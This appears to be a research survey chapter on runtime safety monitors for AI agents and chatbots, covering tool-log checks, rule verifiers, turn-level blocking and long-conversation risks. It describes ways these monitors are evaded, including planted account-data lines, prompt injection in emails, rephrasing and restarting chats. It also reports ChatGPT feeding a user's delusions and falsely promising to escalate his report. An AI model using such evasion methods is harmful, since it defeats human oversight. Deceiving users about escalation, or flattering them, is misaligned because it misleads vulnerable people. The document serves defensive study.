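Here ε limits how far any number in the input may change. The probabilistic version instead measures the share of inputs in this region that keep the same answer:

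$$\text{plr}_\varepsilon(N,x_0)=P\big(N(x)=N(x_0)\ \big|\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\big).$$

Local robustness means that no input in the region changes the answer, while a probabilistic score of 99 percent allows one input in a hundred to change it. That may be acceptable for random typing errors, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63 percent. An attacker who learns from the monitor's reactions could need far fewer attempts.

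To apply RoMA to text, Levy and colleagues create up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing randomly chosen words with others that have similar embeddings. For each variant, they record the model's confidence in its second choice. If these scores don't follow a normal distribution, the researchers transform them mathematically to bring them closer to it. The fitted distribution then gives the probability that the second choice would overtake the first. The method needs the confidence scores but not the model's internal parameters.

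On networks small enough for exact verification, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the correct values. In one set of tests it finished in under 16 minutes, while the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours. These results support the statistical method, but the same comparison isn't possible for a large language model. RoMA would also be slow as a live monitor. If the grounding model takes 50 milliseconds per message, it would need 50 seconds to read 1,000 variants one after another.

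Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings, because they often appear in similar contexts. If a substitution turns "accepted" into "rejected", the grounding model should change its answer. RoMA therefore measures stability under a kind of random change that only partly overlaps with rephrasing.

A word-substitution certificate gives a stronger guarantee. The developer lists the allowed substitutes for each word, and a program proves that no combination of them changes the answer. If ten words in a message each have four substitutes, the certificate covers 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions of the message. Levy and colleagues explain that such formal proofs are infeasible for modern language models because they require access to the network's parameters and the computation can grow exponentially with the network's size. Proofs are much easier for simple text patterns, since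 a program can often check the allowed words directly.

Certificates also combine well with temporal rules. If a certificate proves that every fact in a rule stays the same across the listed wordings, Li and colleagues' result about matching traces implies that the verdict stays the same too. Switching between those wordings then can't change whether the alarm goes off, as long as the rest of the conversation doesn't change.

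It still doesn't cover most of what people mean by rephrasing. Replacing single words won't turn "a colleague has verified me" into "I went through all of this with the last person". A certificate for the first sentence also doesn't cover translations, reordered sentences or claims spread over several turns. And if the grounding step interpreted the original message incorrectly, the certificate proves only that it will make the same error on every listed variant.

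## Facts that rewording cannot change: tool calls, logins and permissions

A monitor can read some facts about a conversation from system records, without a grounding step to infer them from the text. When the phone company's assistant looks up an account, it makes a tool call, a structured request that a program outside the language model carries out. That program can log which tool the assistant called, for which account, and what data came back. Facts recorded in these logs avoid the errors that rewording can cause when a grounding step infers facts from text.

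### The caller's claim against the log

Suppose the monitor sets "identity checked" to true only when the identity-check program reports success for the caller's account. In turn 5, the caller says that a colleague has already verified them. The log contains no successful check, so the fact stays false. It also stays false if the caller rewords the claim, makes it in another language or spreads it over three messages, because the monitor does not use the caller's words to set this fact.

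Rewording can still change what the assistant does. A persuasive caller may get it to request the partner's account, but the monitor can block that request regardless of what persuaded the assistant.

Tool calls also let the monitor act earlier. A monitor that reads draft replies can miss an address spelled backwards. If the monitor blocks the account lookup, the assistant never receives the address and can't disclose it in any form. Blocking the lookup doesn't work if the company's software loads the whole account at the start of the conversation.

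### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about what must happen before a customer-service agent makes a tool call. Under one rule, the agent can retrieve an order only after looking up the customer by email. The lookup must have found a customer, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. The last condition catches a caller who passes the email lookup and then asks for someone else's order.

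Agent-C keeps a trace of tool calls, their results and relevant database facts. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the new call into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. An open-weight model can resume from an earlier point in the unfinished call, but a commercial model has to start the call again.

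The researchers used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers, and added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain. The table shows results with and without Agent-C.

| Agent | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules | Harm on adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
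| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

The perfect scores follow largely from the design, since Agent-C executes only calls that satisfy the rules. The harm score counts only tasks in which the agent also broke a rule, so it is zero when the agent breaks none. The completion rates are more informative because they show that enforcement didn't stop the agents from doing their work. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower average completion rates than the preprint, but the gains are similar. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

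A log can also accurately record a weak check. The retail policy accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, as identification, and someone calling about their partner would know all of these. Agent-C would correctly find that the lookup succeeded and release the order.

Consent is harder to record than a lookup. Some actions need the customer's approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. The log is proof that the agent called the tool, but the agent still had to infer from the conversation whether the customer had agreed.

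### Order, history and count

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a similar monitor, ContrAgent, which needs neither a solver nor control over how the model writes. Its propositions are exact tests of the log, such as "the agent called this tool", "the result matches this pattern", "the caller holds this permission" and "the agent has made at most two transfers". Its rules are written in temporal logic over finite traces, and the monitor updates them by formula progression. A counter outside the logic handles the arithmetic.

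The researchers wrote four short traces that break a rule even though every call in them also occurs in a permitted trace:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Refund (*r*) only after a policy check (*c*) | (¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r |
| No change to a file (*m*) after a money-laundering check (*a*) | G(a → G ¬m) |
| At most two transfers (*t*) | G(count(t) ≤ 2) |
| After reading untrusted text, send (*s*) only with a new confirmation (*k*) | (¬s U k) ∨ G ¬s |

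A stateless check, which sees one call at a time, has to miss all four. The third transfer looks exactly like the first, so the check must either allow both or block both. ContrAgent caught all four and raised no alarm on the permitted versions. However, the last formula doesn't quite match its description, because it has no term for untrusted text. A confirmation given before the agent read any such text would satisfy it.

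A larger test used SOPBench, in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

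With a weaker agent, the prompt's blocking rate fell from 94 to 45 percent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much grounding errors matter when the facts come from a log. They replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs and corrected every error in the most influential proposition, which was whether the forbidden action had succeeded. This raised the share of unsafe runs caught only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent. Recorded facts thus almost eliminate grounding errors in this setting. Nearly all the misses that remained after the correction occurred because the library lacked the necessary rules.

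### When attackers can write to the log

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on recorded runs from three existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant text in emails and other data to redirect an agent. In STAC, a series of individually harmless tool calls ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agents at work. Five general rules required approval before deletions, payments and other risky actions. They flagged 70.1 percent of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o agents and 71.8 percent of STAC's attack chains, but also 29.3 percent of harmless AgentDojo runs. They flagged only 23.6 percent of R-Judge's unsafe records, along with 16.3 percent of its safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in the text itself, such as unsafe advice, and the sequence of tool calls doesn't reveal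 it.

The false alarms in AgentDojo came mainly from missing history. Each run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action, and a rule that requires approval flags every risky action. In τ-bench, by contrast, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before a call that changed data. The phone company's conversations are more like the τ-bench runs.

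The researchers could write a more precise rule where the log held more information. For bank transfers, they flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the results changed in the same direction in pooled runs from other models.

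An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like account data and named the attacker as a known recipient. This cleared 94 percent of the flagged banking runs and 99 percent of the flagged runs in a similar test with email recipients. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines no longer cleared any runs, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The two versions gave identical results on data without planted lines, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

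The phone company would make the same mistake if its monitor searched the transcript for "identity check: passed", because the caller could type those words. The monitor should accept only a result that the identity-check program returned for a matching request. Even then, it depends on that program being correct. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another authorization monitor for agents, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor follows its rule correctly.

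### A proved rule evaluator

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address errors in the program that applies the rules. They wrote the LeanGuard monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that its decisions match the meaning of the temporal rules for every possible history. LeanGuard allows a call under this condition:

$$\text{allow}\iff \bigvee_{p}p\ \land\ \bigwedge_{r}r\ \land\ \bigwedge_{f}\lnot f\ \land\ \text{no error}.$$

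At least one permit *p* must apply, every requirement *r* must hold, and no prohibition *f* may apply. The last term covers missing data. If a list of blocked accounts fails to load, LeanGuard refuses the call, whereas a careless program might treat the account as not on the list.

LeanGuard never treats text inside a tool's output as evidence. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action and details the customer saw. The proof does not cover how free conversation is turned into such a confirmation. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit.

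On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 conversations without a guard, and none with LeanGuard. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when LeanGuard only refused calls. When it also told the agent which rule had failed, success was 70.9 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the unguarded rate.

LeanGuard interfered more with harmless tasks on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. It reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The agents had permission only to read data, so harmless tasks that required changing something failed. In the telecom domain, where few harmless tasks require changes, completion stayed at about 75 percent while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

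### Warning before a violation

All these monitors wait until the agent proposes a forbidden call. ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) present in *PROBGUARD*, estimates whether a violation is likely later on. It describes each moment by a set of yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". From recorded runs, it counts how often one combination of facts follows another, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability xₛ of staying safe from state s then satisfies

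$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,x_{s'},$$

with x = 0 for a violation and x = 1 for a safe ending. ProbGuard intervenes when xₛ falls below a threshold.

In an invented example for the phone company, 80 percent of transitions from the "ordinary" state end the call safely and 20 percent lead to "refused". From "refused", 60 percent end safely, 30 percent return to "ordinary" and 10 percent lead to a breach. If x and y are the chances of staying safe from "ordinary" and "refused", then x = 0.8 + 0.2y and y = 0.6 + 0.3x, which gives about 98 percent for x and 89 percent for y. With a threshold of 90 percent, the monitor warns at the first refusal. But most of those calls would have ended safely, so blocking them all would be excessive. Once a call returns to "ordinary", the earlier refusal no longer affects the estimate unless the developer adds it to the state.

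The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated cars and household agents, not on dialogue. In driving, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms. They learned each driving model from only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. For household agents, adding a risk warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4 percent, while task completion stayed at 80.4 percent of its original level. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6 percent but lowered task completion further.

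### What the records leave out

In 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the harm was in the text of the reply. The agents misreported bills, invented policies or asked for passport details under a pretext. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data in any of these attacks, as expected with read-only permissions. Many harms that build up over a conversation, such as a delusional spiral or a dangerous request split into parts, may involve no tool at all. In those cases, a monitor has only inferred facts to work with.

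A permitted call can still contain harmful content. A monitor can check that an email goes to the right customer without checking whether the text is true. Among the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call, and the other 18 percent used calls whose arguments were all legitimate values. ContrAgent also cannot trace information that the model has rewritten, because it looks for matching values.

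Missing rules are the other large gap. In STAC, 136 of the 483 chains ended in an action that none of the five general rules covered, such as a calendar change. As *Agenra* notes, a monitor can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

### Hard blocks and softer responses

A developer can combine both kinds of fact by giving them different powers. Recorded facts decide whether an action is possible at all, while inferred facts can only make the monitor more careful. For the phone company's account lookup, this might look as follows:

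| Log | Inferred from the conversation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No successful check for this account | Anything | Block the lookup |
| Successful check | No warning signs | Allow it |
| Successful check | The caller seems to be after someone else's data | Ask for a second form of identification |

A caller who rewords their requests to hide every warning sign can avoid an extra question but still has to pass the identity check. After a false alarm, an honest caller has to answer one more question but is not refused. The design fails if an inferred fact can ever authorize an action, for example if the assistant can mark the caller as verified because the caller sounded convincing.

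None of these studies compares such a design with a monitor that uses only one kind of fact. *ToolFence* (2026) uses similar inputs. It gives a language-model judge the recorded origin of each argument in a tool call (the user, a tool or the model itself) and tells it to be stricter with calls that change data than with calls that only read it. The judge still makes the final decision, so the records alone don't trigger a hard block. ProbGuard has the most similar responses, since its household experiments compare a warning with a halt, but the same kind of state triggers both. A proper test would need long conversations, tool logs and attackers who rephrase their requests. Kekatos and colleagues call for a dataset that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels, which would supply much of this.

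## When to intervene, when to stand down, and where a conversation ends

A monitor has an obvious moment to act when the harm is a forbidden account lookup, but the right moment is less clear when harm builds up in text. If the phone company's monitor steps in at turn 2, it turns away people who are honestly calling for a partner, but by turn 7 the caller already has the address.

### The turn that completes the harm

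Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which the assistant's draft reply would complete what a harmful action needs. Let xₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including the draft, and let g be a harmful goal. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in xₜ, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is then

$$t^*=\min\{t:\text{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\},$$

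with t* = ∞ if no turn qualifies. In the phone company conversation, t* is 6 because the draft contains the address. If the assistant drafts another refusal instead, t* is ∞, although the caller has sent exactly the same messages. A monitor that reads only the user's side, as DeepContext does, can't tell these two cases apart.

TurnGate, a monitor by Shen and colleagues, rereads the whole conversation and the draft reply at every turn, then passes or blocks the draft. It keeps no explicit state, but a monitor that does could aim to intervene at the same turn.

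Training TurnGate required conversations with a known closure turn. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity by asking harmless-looking questions. When the assistant refused or gave nothing useful, the attacker returned to an earlier turn and tried a different question. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough information. If so, the conversation ended and that turn was labelled t*. A second model checked that the attacker had enough information at that turn but not at the one before.

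The same program also ran harmless conversations, starting from 400 questions that share vocabulary with the harmful goals, such as one about the sociology of drug trafficking. The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, with up to 20 per starting point. No person labelled the closure turns, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the true closure turn depends on what the attacker already knows.

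A 4-billion-parameter model was first trained on the labelled turns. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing drafts before t* and blocking at t*, and penalised it for missing t*, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking too early. The penalty for an early block can shrink as the block gets closer to t*. Under the main scoring rule, a block at turn 2 earns half the credit if t* is 4.

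| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate after the first stage only | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
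| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stops 82 percent of the attacks, counting early blocks. An early block prevents the harm as well as a block at t* does. Its drawback is that it can also stop honest users whose first questions look like an attacker's, but the column for harmless conversations already measures that. Blocking at exactly t* therefore matters less than it may seem.

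TurnGate interrupts one harmless conversation in six, which is a high rate, though these conversations were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. Versions trained and tested on a single subject did much better, interrupting 2.6 percent of harmless conversations in chemistry and 7.1 percent in cybersecurity. But they didn't transfer well to other subjects. The chemistry version missed 50.3 percent of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8 percent for the cybersecurity version. The test set is also less varied than its size suggests, because it comes from about 60 harmful goals.

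Fixed test conversations don't change after a block. When the automated attacker faced TurnGate directly, it achieved 26 percent of its goals in one round of five attempts and just under 68 percent after five rounds. Against the best competing monitor, it achieved about 77 percent after five rounds.

### Other responses to an alarm

Blocking is the right response only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p be the probability that the conversation is harmful, h the harm that an intervention would prevent, and c its cost to an honest user. Intervening is worthwhile when ph > (1 − p)c, or

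$$p>\frac{c}{c+h}.$$

Suppose preventing the disclosure of an address is worth 100 units, while asking an honest caller for a PIN does 1 unit of harm and refusing to help them does 20. The company should then ask for the PIN once p exceeds 1 percent, but refuse only above 17 percent. In the belief-state example, p was 3.9 percent after turn 3 and 29 percent after turn 4, so asking for the PIN would have been justified one turn before refusing. The calculation assumes that both responses would prevent the harm. A PIN request probably would, but asking why the caller wants the address might not, because the caller can lie.

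Several monitors can respond in more than one way. Miah and colleagues' TRACE chooses an action at every turn based on the user's inferred intent. Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning, added friction, an entry in an audit log, or a stricter policy for the rest of the session.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | The user gets no answer | Refusal can leave someone in danger without help |
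| Ask a question | A short delay | The user can lie unless the company can check the answer |
| Switch to a stricter model | A less useful answer | The second model can miss the same thing |
| Send to human review | A stranger reads the conversation | Review is usually too slow to stop a reply |
| Correct the reply | Possibly a worse answer | The monitor needs to know what a safe reply would be |

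OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review flagged conversations. They read each conversation in context, along with any relevant behaviour over time, and can dismiss the alarm, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, ten million harmless conversations a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes per alarm would take about 100 people. A reviewer who reads turn 6 the next morning is also too late to keep the address from the caller, so human review is better suited to decisions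 about accounts than to individual replies.

### Correcting a reply instead of refusing

A refusal isn't always safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. It learns an estimate of

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge0}\ell(s_t),$$

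where z is the system's record of the situation, π is a way of acting from now on, and ℓ(sₜ) is the distance from failure at time t. V is therefore the smallest distance from failure that the system will reach if it does its best. If V is negative, the system can no longer avoid failure. ReGuard makes the same estimate for each proposed action and replaces the action if the estimate isn't positive.

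In simulated driving, ReGuard safely reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs when it chose every action. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 39.5 percent. A version of Llama Guard trained to stop the car when it detected danger had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation. No more cars reached the goal than without a guard. Adding a recovery procedure helped little because the guard looked only one step ahead, and by the time it raised an alarm, it was often too late to steer away.

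In chat, too, TurnGate's closure turn is the last chance to block, but a monitor meant to steer the conversation somewhere safer has to act earlier.

In another experiment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, which is closer to a chatbot's position. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent for an ordinary driver and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent for one who responded only to urgent advice. These gains are modest, given that the researchers told the model which manoeuvre was correct. ReGuard also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Nobody has a reliable simulator of how a reply affects a person in distress, so developers have to rely on experts to judge what a good reply is.

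### How suspicion should fade

SpecGuard records violations permanently but drops an unfinished pattern after one turn unless it is renewed. A permanent record makes sense for an audit, because nothing that happens later can undo a disclosure in turn 6. But the phone company can't tell from that disclosure whether a question about phone plans in turn 30 is dangerous.

In other monitors, earlier turns lose their effect over time. Mishra and colleagues' refusal score uses a window of six turns, so a refusal in turn 4 has no effect from turn 10 onward. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a series of separate safety checks, describes THRD's risk score as decaying over time, although THRD's refusals do not decay.

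The simplest form of decay multiplies the old score by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the risk xₜ of the new turn:

$$R_t=\lambda R_{t-1}+x_t.$$

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 3 and stands down below 0.5. A novelist's questions about poisons raise the score to 2.5, and the novelist then asks only about recipes, which add nothing. Another user starts at 0 and slowly collects facts about a stranger, which adds 0.3 per turn.

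| λ | Turns until the novelist's score is below 0.5 | Limit of the other user's score | Turns until the other user triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | Never |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.5 | Never |
| 0.9 | 16 | 3.0 | Never |
| 0.95 | 32 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 1 | Never | None | 10 |

A constant risk of x per turn brings the score towards x/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.8, a user whose risk stays below 0.6 per turn can continue forever without an alarm. Raising λ to 0.95 catches the slow collector after 14 turns, but keeps the novelist under suspicion for 32 turns. Keeping λ at 0.8 and lowering the alarm threshold to 1 would catch the collector at turn 5, but the novelist's questions would already have triggered an alarm.

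This conflict arises because a single score combines information that should fade with information that should persist. Suspicion about someone's intentions can reasonably weaken when they change the subject. Facts that the assistant has revealed should stay on record, because the user still knows them twenty turns later. With an explicit state, a developer can set a different rule for each entry. The list of disclosed facts can be permanent, the entry "the assistant refused" can last until a successful identity check, and a general risk score can decay.

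A monitor can also wait for several low-risk turns in a row before it stands down. This keeps it from switching on and off when the score hovers around the threshold, but an attacker can easily fill those turns with small talk. A successful identity check is a much better reason to stand down because it removes the original cause for concern.

### New chats and several accounts

If the monitor's memory lasts only as long as the chat, a user can erase it by opening a new chat. Anthropic allows some Claude models to end a conversation as a last resort, for instance when a user persists with abuse. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, the user can then start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and try again. TurnGate's automated attacker similarly goes back to earlier turns, which helps explain why its success rate more than doubled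 over five rounds. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that some attacks become detectable only across sessions.

OpenAI's safety summaries carry some of this information from one chat to the next. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In its tests on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

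Notes tied to one account don't help if the user opens another. When OpenAI bans someone for a serious violation, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do this, a company has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, which may mean collecting or comparing identifying data about harmless users too.

Sometimes the company can attach the record to whatever needs protection instead of to the caller. The phone company could store "three failed attempts to get this address today" with the partner's account. This catches a caller who switches phones, without a profile of them. The method works for accounts and files, but a dangerous chemical recipe has no account to attach the record to.

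A risk record about a person is sensitive, especially if it concerns suicidal thoughts, and it can be wrong. If a monitor creates an unjustified note in 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, a person who has 300 conversations a year has a 26 percent chance of getting at least one. If the company deletes each note after 30 conversations, the chance that an unjustified note is on file at any given time is about 3 percent. Short retention limits the damage from false alarms, but it makes risk that builds slowly across conversations harder to detect, just as fast decay does within a chat.

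Shen and colleagues recommend limits on retention and access, user consent and a way to appeal. Readable notes make appeals easier because a person can dispute a specific statement. When OpenAI announced its safety summaries, it didn't mention a way for users to read or correct them.

### Long conversations without an attacker

A person in growing distress may describe it indirectly, and a monitor can miss it, but they usually aren't choosing words to evade the monitor. An explicit state should therefore be more reliable for this person than against an attacker with the same vocabulary.

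OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. In its example, ChatGPT correctly mentions a suicide hotline when someone first expresses intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. A stored fact such as "the user has expressed suicidal intent" would be just as available at turn 200 as at turn 2, although the assistant would still have to act on it.

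A sign of crisis should stay in the dialogue state when the user changes the subject. In a test with accounts for users aged 13 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude held firm after such signs even when testers pushed back or tried to talk about something else. The response to a user in crisis must also differ from the response to an attacker. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs people to crisis lines in self-harm cases, and in August 2025 it said it didn't refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

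Anthropic also uses a classifier that displays a banner with helplines when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A false alarm costs the user very little, so the classifier can use a low threshold. In December 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude's own replies, which it tested without the usual system instructions:

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations over several turns | Continuing a conversation that had already gone wrong |
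|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The figures show the share of responses that were appropriate. The three models do almost equally well on single messages but differ much more on the longer tests. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the gap is a good reason to test whole conversations.

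*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) also reports a large improvement, with 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in long, challenging conversations at over 95 percent. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by another 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. A rate can't exceed 100 percent, so before the second update, the model must have given the intended response in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm test cases. OpenAI designed these cases to be especially difficult, which probably explains the difference from the earlier 95 percent.

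The company ran all of these tests itself. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Delusional spirals are harder to interrupt than an acute crisis because the user may never say anything that is alarming on its own. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words from one such case. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript. The warning signs were therefore detectable in the assistant's replies, without inferring the user's intent.

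When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report their conversation to OpenAI, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. As with identity checks, a monitor should record an escalation only when the system that handles reports confirms it.

Even newer models have difficulty changing course during a conversation. Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Some of these conversations may not have needed correcting, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies. Haiku 4.5 did best because its training emphasised pushback, which Anthropic found could feel excessive to users.

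A count of how often the assistant has endorsed an implausible claim would be a more useful basis for making it more critical than the length of the conversation, provided the grounding step can recognise such claims and tell whether the user believes them or is writing fiction. A reminder that Anthropic added to long chats told Claude to avoid praise and, according to a critic in UX Magazine, to look for symptoms of mental illness. The critic complains that the reminder treats long conversations as inherently suspicious. A turn count is a dialogue state that takes very little compute and that rewording can't change, but it doesn't distinguish someone writing a novel from someone losing touch with reality.
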